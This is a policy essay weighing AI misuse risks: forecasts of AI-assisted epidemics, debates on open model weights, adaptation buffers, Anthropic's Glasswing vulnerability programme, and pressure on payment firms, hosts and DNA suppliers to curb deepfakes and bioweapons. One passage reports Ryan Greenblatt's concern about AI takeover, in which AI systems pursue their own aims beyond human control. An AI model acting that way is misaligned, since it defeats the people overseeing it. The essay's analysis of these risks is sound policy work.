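There have been no AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate r, so people have asked experts to guess. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the results of a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, under various assumptions about AI. The experts' median answers were:

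| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts' forecasts therefore imply that the safeguards, though partial, would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds in that scenario and about two-thirds of the total. If the yearly chances stayed the same for 20 years, which nobody in the survey predicted, the chance of at least one such epidemic under the second formula would be 22% without the safeguards, 8% with them, and 6% at the original 0.3%.

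But the safeguards were demanding. The leading models would have to be closed and protected against prompts designed to get round their refusals, and major economies would have to require synthetic DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. If a model with the same abilities became available with open weights, only the DNA checks would still work as intended. The 0.4% forecast applies to a world where such models have been kept closed, so it is not evidence that open ones are manageable.

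Most participants in the survey expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that when the institute later questioned 77 superforecasters and specialists, their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two panels were different, and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, the contrast suggests that people's forecasts about an imagined situation are a poor guide to what they will believe once they are in it.

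The later panel was responding to Active Site's laboratory trial. Before seeing the results, its median member expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the main tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists overestimated the novices most. Despite this surprise, when 65 of the 77 members estimated the risk again three months later, the median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and more than half of the 65 did not lower their forecasts.

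For a hypothetical new trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the panel's median risk estimate was 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the earlier survey. So the panel expected practical help for novices to raise the risk, but by much less than fivefold when their success rate rose fivefold. One reason may be that "human-caused" includes accidents at legitimate laboratories, which no restriction on novices would prevent.

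Individual answers varied widely around all these medians. In the later panel's first round, a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference. Someone at the bottom of that range could reasonably consider most safeguards a waste of money, while someone at the top would see few better ways to spend it.

Righetti's estimates cover the narrower danger of individuals or groups of up to five people starting an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He puts the chance at 0.15% a year today and at about 1% if AI gives science graduates the help described above and nobody adds safeguards. That would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the 14,000 figure runs from about 1,000 to 305,000, and the 11 experts and superforecasters who reviewed his work gave a median of 8,000.

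If his central figures are right, even a perfect safeguard on AI models could remove only about 85% of the risk, because the original 0.15% comes from people who don't need AI's help. He describes that original risk as far below other public health priorities, but he values the 12,000 extra deaths at roughly $100 billion a year, which he says meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### Greenblatt's estimate

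In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave a much higher estimate. He estimated that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year, in expectation, than if only closed and well-guarded models had that ability. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%.

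Those numbers are not quite consistent. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths, and 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.33%. Allowing for pandemics far worse than Covid-19 could explain the difference, and he does stress that the harm is heavy-tailed. But at exactly 0.1%, the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people to give 100,000 expected deaths. It is safer to read his estimate, which he calls very uncertain, as tens of thousands of deaths a year, perhaps 100,000.

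Greenblatt's figure is about eight times Righetti's increase of 12,000, even though Righetti estimates a larger rise in the chance of an epidemic, about 0.85 percentage points compared with the 0.33 that Greenblatt's total implies. But Righetti assumes a typical toll of only 2.5 million and leaves out larger groups and states. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad a successful attack would be, which no trial with novices can settle.

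A single release adds much less risk than the whole class of models. When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b later in 2025, Greenblatt estimated that the release would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths. He thought the model probably fell short of the dangerous level, and that the number would have been higher if other developers had been more careful. Kapoor and colleagues recommend this kind of marginal reasoning, which has the weakness already described.

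Unusually, Greenblatt counts these deaths as a real harm and still thinks openly releasing such models is probably worth it. He worries most about loss of control, in which very capable AI systems pursue aims of their own and people can't stop them. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from that and other causes at perhaps a fifth of humanity. He thinks open weights reduce this larger danger by letting researchers outside the companies alter models and examine how they work, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

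A fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of open models would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced that expected toll by one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or be sure that open models would reduce the toll rather than raise it. Greenblatt says that open models may also help people outside the leading companies make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. If the harm from that were slightly larger than the benefit to safety research, the same calculation would count against release.

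His practical advice is more cautious than the calculation suggests. He does not campaign for releasing such models, and he thinks a company that released one without a decision by some impartial and legitimate body would be acting aggressively. He also thinks people worried about a takeover should not use their influence to campaign against release. He says developers should at least remove virology from the training data and argue publicly for better checks on DNA orders. He expects to oppose open release once models can greatly speed up AI research or the development of new biological weapons.

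One critic objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and did most of their work on small ones. If so, developers could release only small models with little loss to safety research. Small models become dangerous later than large ones, and customers would hardly notice if the small ones lacked knowledge of virology. Greenblatt agreed that the research benefit of opening the largest models was uncertain, but expected it to grow as the tools for working with them improved. He also conceded that the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave outside researchers better access to their closed models, which would provide some of the same benefit without giving terrorists the weights.

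Greenblatt also guessed that companies and governments would probably stop releasing models once they became dangerous enough. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a 2026 essay, is less confident that the danger will stay manageable. It argues that nearly all the defences proposed by Dario Amodei of Anthropic depend on attackers not having a model's weights, and so fail if capable open models keep appearing. Moonshot's decision to withhold some cyber ability slightly supports Greenblatt's guess, although the company still planned to publish the rest of the model.

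People killed in an epidemic would also gain nothing from safer AI ten years later, and neither the developer nor the safety researchers would have asked whether they accepted the risk. Greenblatt insists that a legitimate decision-maker make this choice, which partly answers the objection, but no such body exists, and for now each developer decides alone.

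## How much time did delay buy, and was it used?

Keeping a model's weights private usually only delays public access, because another developer soon releases something similar. How much the delay helps depends largely on what other people do in the meantime. For image generators, the delay was about four months, from OpenAI's first demonstrations of DALL-E 2 to the public release of Stable Diffusion.

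### Four months in 2022

OpenAI spent those months watching how its early users behaved and adjusting its filters. This protected people only from misuse of its own service. Virginia and California had passed laws against sexual deepfakes in 2019, but there is little sign that governments or large websites prepared for a free generator that anyone could download. The main measures came years later.

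| Measure | Date | Months after Stable Diffusion's release |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's offence of sharing intimate deepfakes takes effect | January 2024 | 17 |
| Civitai bans models and images of real people | May 2025 | 33 |
| The United States makes publishing intimate deepfakes a federal crime | May 2025 | 33 |
| American platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | May 2026 | 45 |

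Few legislatures could have passed a contentious law in four months, and a couple more months would have helped little. Civitai could change its rules at any time, but it acted in the same month as the federal government. It seems to have had no reason to act sooner, and a longer delay would not have given it one.

Google's decision to withhold the code for DreamBooth bought 11 days.

### The adaptation buffer

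Such an interval could do much more good if people planned for it, as Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of the case for keeping dangerous models out of reach, including that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that only strict, lasting restrictions can deal with the danger.

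Her reason is that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government can find out who is building the most powerful AI by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But to keep terrorists from getting a certain amount of help with a virus, it has to restrict that same level of help year after year, as more people become able to afford it.

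If costs kept falling as fast as GPT-3's did, a capability that cost $1 billion to develop would cost $10 million after four years and $100,000 after eight. A regulator who began by inspecting a handful of companies would end up inspecting small firms and private homes, and would still miss some of them. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in the soil made anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

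She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. In that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences. She supports modest efforts to lengthen the buffer, including the current practice of releasing open models months or years after closed ones. Better forecasting also helps, because defenders who see a capability coming can start preparing before it exists.

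Toner does not promise that this will be enough, and she writes that she would not like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer even if no new model were released.

### Restriction or resilience?

Toner was responding to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for governments to track advanced AI chips, help companies protect model weights from theft, and agree internationally not to publish models as capable as expert virologists. It also contains a good objection to relying on a buffer, which is that some defences may take longer to build than any buffer lasts.

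Power and water companies often leave known flaws unfixed for years or decades. Some of their systems have to run without interruption, and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. In biology, researchers still have no cure for many viruses, and a new pathogen could spread while they looked for a cure. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage in both fields. They would restrict access to models that could help with biological or cyber attacks, since nobody can take back published weights.

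This is a strong argument that defence will be slow, but it does not show that restriction can last long enough. The computing used to train a model predicts its performance very well, with a correlation above 95%, which supports controlling chips to limit who trains the largest models. Chip controls do much less to stop someone running a downloaded model on a few chips, and they do not stop the same performance from getting cheaper over time, which was Toner's point. Defence may be slow and restriction may also fail to last, in which case dangerous models will become available before the defences are ready.

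The two sides also disagree less than the word "nonproliferation" suggests. Toner has found that many people who use it actually want to delay open releases by a year or two while defenders prepare, and she doesn't object to that.

Sayash Kapoor, who led the 2024 survey of marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, make a firmer case against restriction in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Enforcing the ban on spreading nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked as well as it has because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no such physical bottleneck. To keep a capability scarce, governments would have to license models and perhaps control what researchers publish. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software on similar grounds but had to give up, and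 encryption then made online banking possible.

They would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, whatever their source. For cyber attacks, this includes paying people to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. For biological attacks, it includes checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access to advanced AI "might be helpful in the short run". But they think defenders would gain a few months at most, and they worry that a society relying on restriction would be badly hurt if one technical advance suddenly made capable models cheap to train.

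Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders adopted them. That precedent is less reassuring now, because a person still had to turn each flaw into an attack, whereas OpenAI's latest models can take over a defended test network without help.

Their explanation of why governments neglect resilience also partly weakens their case. They say resilience needs money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government is bad at, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. If governments are that slow, the defences will be late and a delay is worth more.

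### The value of a delay

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model in month 0, becomes widely available in month S, and meets adequate defences only from month D. The number of months in which people are exposed to it is

max(0, D − S)

If developers or governments delay wide access by d months while work on the defences continues as planned, exposure becomes

max(0, D − S − d)

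With S = 4, D = 36 and d = 6, exposure falls from 32 months to 26, about 19%. If each exposed month brought a 1% chance of a serious attack, the expected number of attacks would fall from 0.32 to 0.26. That could save many lives, but most of the exposure would remain, and removing all of it would take a delay of 32 months.

A delay can also be too long. If the defences were ready in month 7, exposure without a delay would last three months, so the second half of a six-month delay would only keep the model from its legitimate users. Finishing the defences six months earlier is worth as much as a six-month delay, and it doesn't make those users wait. A government deciding where to spend money can therefore compare the price of gaining a month each way.

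All this assumes that somebody is already working on the defences. Suppose instead that nobody starts until the first serious attack, which comes w months after the capability spreads, and that the work then takes L months. The defences are ready in month S + w + L, so exposure lasts

w + L

The formula no longer contains S. If the first attack comes two months after exposure begins and the work then takes 30 months, people are exposed for 32 months, from month 4 to month 36. A six-month delay postpones the exposure to months 10 through 42 but does not shorten it.

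The deepfake history was closer to this second case. Congress passed its law after a classmate made fake nudes of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old Texan, and other girls at her school in October 2023. If Stable Diffusion had come out six months later, such cases and the law would probably have come later too. Delay still has some value, since people go unharmed in the meantime and may find better defences for other reasons. But the main benefit of an adaptation buffer comes from starting work before anyone is hurt.

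The formulas treat defences as finished on a single day, although in practice they are completed in stages. They also assume that delay does not slow the defenders, which is doubtful if defenders need the model to find out what it can do. A developer can avoid this problem by giving defenders the model first.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source programmers access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In a passage quoted by Security Affairs, Anthropic explained that many companies would soon have equally capable models, and that none, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. The project was in effect an adaptation buffer, and unlike in 2022, people started work immediately.

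They were right to hurry, because if open models lagged behind Mythos Preview by the usual four to seven months, an open equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. In June, the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) also warned, on behalf of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies, that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months.

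The most quoted result is that few of the flaws Glasswing found have been fixed. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. The count comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which also found that the number of fixes had risen by only 15 since September.

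On the same date, Anthropic's own summary (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws, of which 629 had been patched, more than the ledger shows. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, Anthropic's figure is larger because it includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. That figure was 421 in September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so it rose by 208 while the ledger's rose by 15. Fixes had not stalled, although Garrity has reason to complain about records that disagree.

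Even on the better count, maintainers are falling behind. As of 22 May, 1,596 flaws had been reported and 97 patched, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Over the next five and a half months, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

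Some of the backlog isn't dangerous. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that Stenberg had analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones, Poireault writes. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. If many reports are wrong or trivial, the backlog contains fewer real dangers than its size suggests, but maintainers still have to read every report to find them.

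The shortage of people begins with checking possible flaws, before anyone reports them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October but had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand. AI has made flaws much easier to find, so the defenders' pace now depends mostly on how fast people can check, report and repair them.

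Large companies seem to have used the time better than volunteer maintainers, who can't hire more staff when the reports arrive. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. As Cornelißen points out, the ledger leaves out what such partners fix in their own products, so it captures Glasswing's weakest results.

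A released patch also protects nobody until people install it. It may help attackers at first, because they can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Hospitals and power companies, where a successful attack would do the most harm, are among the slowest to install patches. For them, the date to use in the formula may be years after the maintainer finishes the patch.

VulnCheck found evidence of attackers using only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may never have been much use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them first. We can't tell which from the count. By October, Anthropic had started to widen access to Glasswing, merging it with another scheme into three tiers of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

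Glasswing therefore shows that a company can use a restricted release to get useful work done, and that seven months was far too little time to finish it. More money for maintainers would probably have helped more than a few more months of restriction.

### Withholding a discovery

In December 2026, developers held back knowledge instead of a model. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act".

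Secrecy suits this case unusually well because defenders can act without knowing the secret. They need to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, which use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. A maintainer in Project Glasswing, by contrast, has to know exactly where a flaw is to fix it, and every person told could leak it.

The work will still take years. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order earlier in the year moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and that Google aims for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended. (Otto links the government's warning to Anthropic's published work on lattice cryptography, but the companies say the weaknesses are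 unrelated to it.)

Suppose somebody else discovers the same weaknesses at the end of 2027, and every organization finishes exactly on its deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI would be ready, but Google would be exposed for one to two years and federal agencies for two to three. Another six months of secrecy would shorten Google's and the agencies' exposure by six months each. It would not help Anthropic or OpenAI further, because they would already have finished.

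Nobody knows how long the secret will last. The companies warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and they quote the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The US government said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but its statement gives no date by which they might.

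*NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages. If they later learn how to break the encryption, they can read what they have stored, even if the sender has since changed methods. Delaying that discovery protects a stored message only if the delay lasts until the contents no longer matter. The NSA also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, so buyers can make the problem worse during the time that secrecy is meant to give them.

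Withholding the findings prevents outside experts from judging how urgent the danger is or whether the companies have described it correctly. That is tolerable here because organisations had good reasons to replace the old cryptography anyway. It would be much harder to accept if the remedy were expensive and useless for anything else.

### How long biological defences take

Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because the companies' own tests showed that models were approaching this capability. She cited an OpenAI safety document that described its models as on the cusp of it, months before the company gave the same warning about GPT-5.2. She listed four defences to build in the meantime: checks on orders for synthetic DNA, better vaccines and drugs, stocks of protective equipment, and disease monitoring.

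Vaccines are probably the slowest defence to develop. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and that December regulators authorised the first vaccines backed by large trials. Eleven months was a record, and that speed relied on years of earlier research into related viruses. An international effort aims to cut this to 100 days, but if new infections doubled every five days, one case would still lead to about a million in that time.

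Governments can have the means ready to make a vaccine quickly, including factories, trial sites and vaccine designs that researchers can adapt, but they cannot stockpile a vaccine against a pathogen that does not exist yet. Building these means takes years of steady funding, but in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that was fastest to produce in 2020.

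Protective equipment is quicker because a government can buy it before knowing what the pathogen will be. A good mask works against many airborne diseases and can be stored for years. In March 2020, the US national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials thought a year of a severe pandemic would require. Filling such a gap would probably take a year or two of large orders in normal times, but much longer once every country was trying to buy masks at once.

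People need monitoring to know when to put the masks on. The United States set up a national system for testing sewage in September 2020, months after Covid-19 arrived, and then spent years extending it. Such systems mostly look for known diseases. Finding an unfamiliar one requires reading all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more and has been tried mainly in pilot projects. A national version is therefore likely to be years away, even if it is funded.

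Checks on DNA orders need little new technology, so in principle they could be ready soonest. President Biden ordered rules for them in October 2023. From April 2025, 18 months later, federally funded buyers were due to use only suppliers that carry out checks. The rules did not cover private buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

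By 2026, work on resilience still consisted largely of recommendations. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan urged governments to act and called the official record on resilience "underwhelming". They had not yet seen concrete federal action even on AI measures that people on both sides of the argument support.

Suppose Congress required checks on all DNA orders at the start of 2027, and the system took 18 months to set up. If an open model able to help novices appeared at the end of 2027, people would be exposed for six months before the checks began, and delaying the model's release by six months would close that gap. If faster vaccine production took until the end of 2031, the same delay would cut four years of exposure to three and a half. But if Congress acted only after the model was public, the checks would arrive 18 months after the release, however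 long the developer had delayed it.

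## Which companies could be pressed to cut off abuse, and do weapons have equivalents?

A DNA supplier that refuses a suspicious order can stop an attack without knowing anything else about the attacker's plans. The supplier is a chokepoint, an intermediary that many misusers must go through and that can turn them away. People who make deepfakes also depend on chokepoints, and since 2023 journalists, campaigners and payment companies have put pressure on several of them. The mixed results help show when such pressure works.

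### A few developers, very many users

Kamachee and colleagues trace the supply chain behind intimate deepfakes from the developer of an open model, through the sites where hobbyists share altered versions, to the undressing services built on these models. The pictures then spread through forums, messaging apps and social media.

This chain has a few companies at the start and a great many users at the end. A few developers make the popular models, and a handful of sites, chiefly Civitai and Hugging Face, distribute the variants. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 people had uploaded all of Civitai's "celebrity" variants. One of them had uploaded 975, and about half had uploaded only one. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading undressing sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025. Civitai could remove every celebrity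 variant from its site by changing a rule, but police would have to identify those visitors one at a time, in dozens of countries.

The undressing services also rely on a few large companies. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 of these sites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Visitors could log in to 53 with a Google account. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that a smaller number of connected groups often run such sites.

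Pressure on companies like these can work quickly because they don't have to prove a crime before dropping a customer. They also have little reason to resist, since abusers bring a large payment company a good deal of bad publicity and only a tiny share of its revenue. This speed is also worrying, because a payment company can cut off lawful businesses just as easily, and those businesses have no court to appeal to.

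### What happened at Civitai

For years Civitai banned sexual images of real people but allowed image-model variants that could produce them. A user could upload a variant depicting an actress as long as the sample pictures weren't sexual, and another could upload one depicting a sexual act. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how people downloaded both and combined them on their own computers. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports that by January 2025, files designed to reproduce real people made up about 15% of the site's add-ons for image models. Civitai also had a leaderboard for people who made celebrity variants.

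The company had already tried a narrower rule. Its users could offer small payments, called bounties, for a variant or picture they wanted, and in August 2024 it banned bounties for depictions of real people. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, identified 323 such requests from the scheme's first 15 months and report that deepfake bounties were still on the site when they wrote. Their data end in January 2025, so they can't show how many people made new requests after that, but leaving forbidden requests on display is weak enforcement.

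Civitai moved much faster when its income was at risk. Early in May 2025 it restricted some adult content to satisfy its card payment processor, but the processor cut it off anyway. From 23 May, users could no longer buy the site's currency or start memberships by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. At about the same time, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. It told users that it had to do this that week, as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, the new American law against publishing intimate deepfakes. The laws probably made the payment companies more nervous, so the effects of legal and payment pressure are hard to separate, but the payment companies set the deadline.

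Users had begun saving the variants as soon as they heard about the pressure. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they had moved over 5,000 to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind. They gave the files bland names so that searches for a celebrity wouldn't find them, and built a separate website where people could look up each file.

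Even so, the ban made most of the variants harder to find. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and about a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face by July. More were still arriving, and others were surely on private drives. But a member of the archiving project told Maiberg that many thousands could not be saved, and a prolific maker of deepfakes complained that the removals had really affected him.

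It is unclear how much the ban protected anyone, since hobbyists can still train new variants at home in minutes. Someone who wanted pictures of a classmate usually had to do that or use an undressing site even before the ban, because no stranger had uploaded a variant of her. The ban probably helped celebrities and minor internet personalities most.

Hugging Face was much less responsive. Its policy forbids sexual content made without consent, but it removed only some of the models that journalists sent it links to, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. One model, aimed at producing sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager, had been up for almost five months. It must have been uploaded before Civitai's ban, so Hugging Face's problem did not begin with uploaders who moved from Civitai after the ban. Transformer's *Hugging Face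 hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that a year later the site still hosted many such tools, and most of the uploaders the journalists had identified still had accounts.

The difference probably has more to do with money than with principles. Deepfakes attracted many of Civitai's users and put its card payments in danger. They are a very small part of Hugging Face's business, and there is no sign that any payment company has threatened it over them. Tensor.Art, a rival to Civitai, faced the same threat as Civitai and "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies can cut off abuse on several sites at once because these sites tend to need the same few card networks.

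### Hosts, app stores and advertisers

Losing its cloud provider did Civitai less damage than losing card payments. OctoML, the cloud company that generated pictures for Civitai's users, dropped it in December 2023 after journalists revealed that some of the pictures could be child pornography (Engadget, *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*). Civitai was still selling image generation 17 months later. Many companies rent out computers, so OctoML was easier to replace.

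App stores have acted mainly when someone gave them a list of offending apps. Apple removed 15 undressing apps and Google removed seven after hearing from researchers and reporters, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*. The stores also offer a way around the card companies. Users can buy Telegram's currency, Stars, through Apple or Google and spend it on undressing services inside the messaging app. ISD says this bypasses the usual payment checks.

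Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, promised in June 2025 to crack down on advertisements for undressing services, but it ran more than 25,000 of them that year. In 2026, Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that at least 5,909 of the new advertisements promoted websites or publishers that Indicator's reporters had already identified to Meta. Meta had clear information about whom to refuse, but it earns money from each advertisement, and no company it depends on seems to have penalized it for running them.

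### Did the abuse fall or move?

The best evidence is the closure of MrDeepFakes, then one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes. It shut down in May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and blamed the loss of data and a "critical service provider", according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for the effects on three other forums. For each forum, they combined post counts from several ordinary pornographic sections to forecast how the deepfake section would have grown without the law and the closure, then compared the forecast with the actual number of posts up to the end of September. One forum's deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than forecast, and the AI section of another received 103 more.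 On 4chan, an anonymous message board, the board for sexual requests received about 3,300 more. In a sample of 1,000 request threads from that board, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

They conclude that the abuse moved rather than fell, but MrDeepFakes users could hardly account for the whole rise, even if the site had become much busier towards the end. It had received 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 130 a week, and the increase on the first forum alone was more than five times that. The rise on that forum had also begun in March, before the closure. Better tools may have increased demand everywhere, and publicity about the law may have added to it. The forecasts can't separate the effects of these causes from the effect of the closure.

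The period also includes the four months after Civitai's ban, so any reduction the ban caused in posting on these forums was smaller than the increase from other causes. Indicator found that visits to the ten leading undressing sites rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025. Abuse might have grown faster without the closures, but no published count shows that total abuse fell.

### What makes a chokepoint work

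Civitai gave way to its card processor because few companies can process cards, and it could not easily replace the one it had. OctoML was easier to replace. Meta knew about the advertisements but had little to lose by running them. Hugging Face's archive was harder to police because the uploaders had disguised it. These cases suggest five conditions for cutting off abuse by pressing intermediaries: there are few intermediaries, misusers have to deal with them repeatedly, the intermediaries can see the misuse, they have something to lose by allowing it, and misusers cannot easily replace them.

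A mediocre check by an intermediary can catch most businesses that depend on its services month after month, even if it misses most one-time buyers. Suppose a payment company has a 20% chance each month of noticing that a customer runs an undressing site. The chance that the site goes unnoticed for a year is 0.8 to the 12th power, or about 7%. A buyer who needs the intermediary only once faces the same 20% risk and goes unnoticed 80% of the time.

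The table applies the conditions to Civitai and to three kinds of company that an attacker might need.

| Condition | Card processors (Civitai) | DNA suppliers | AI companies (cyber attacks) | Cryptocurrency exchanges (ransoms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few intermediaries | Yes | Fairly few, in many countries | Few with the best models | A few large ones, many small |
| Repeated dealings | Yes, every sale | Perhaps only one order | Yes, many requests | Yes, for a working gang |
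| Visible misuse | Yes, the site was public | Often, from the order itself | Often, but defenders ask similar things | Partly; payments leave a public trail |
| Something to lose | Yes | Yes, for established firms | Yes | Not for exchanges that court criminals |
| No easy substitute | Nearly | No, some suppliers don't check | No, open models exist | No, but moving costs time and money |

### Biology has a physical chokepoint

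Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, and most laboratories buy it from specialist firms. A careful supplier compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Unlike a card processor, it can see the ingredient itself. Refusing the order also has a more lasting effect than deleting a file, because physical DNA can't be uploaded to another site, whereas Civitai's users could save thousands of variants to Hugging Face in a few weeks.

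However, a supplier that misses a dangerous order may have no later chance to prevent an attack. By contrast, a payment company can close an undressing site's account in June even if it missed the site in January, and this still helps people who would otherwise have become victims after June.

Coverage is uneven too. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check orders and customers, has long estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes commercially. A malicious order may be less likely than that to be checked. Ordinary customers choose a supplier for its price and speed, so most of them end up with a member, but an attacker has a reason to look for a supplier outside the consortium. The remaining 20% therefore matters far more for security than its size suggests.

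Suppose 80% of suppliers check orders and those suppliers catch 90% of dangerous ones, so a supplier picked at random has a 72% chance of stopping a dangerous order. If suppliers tell nobody about their refusals, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the first refusal alerts the other suppliers and the police, he has a 28% chance of avoiding that alert. In this example, sharing refusals does more good than improving each supplier's detection from 90% to 95%. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

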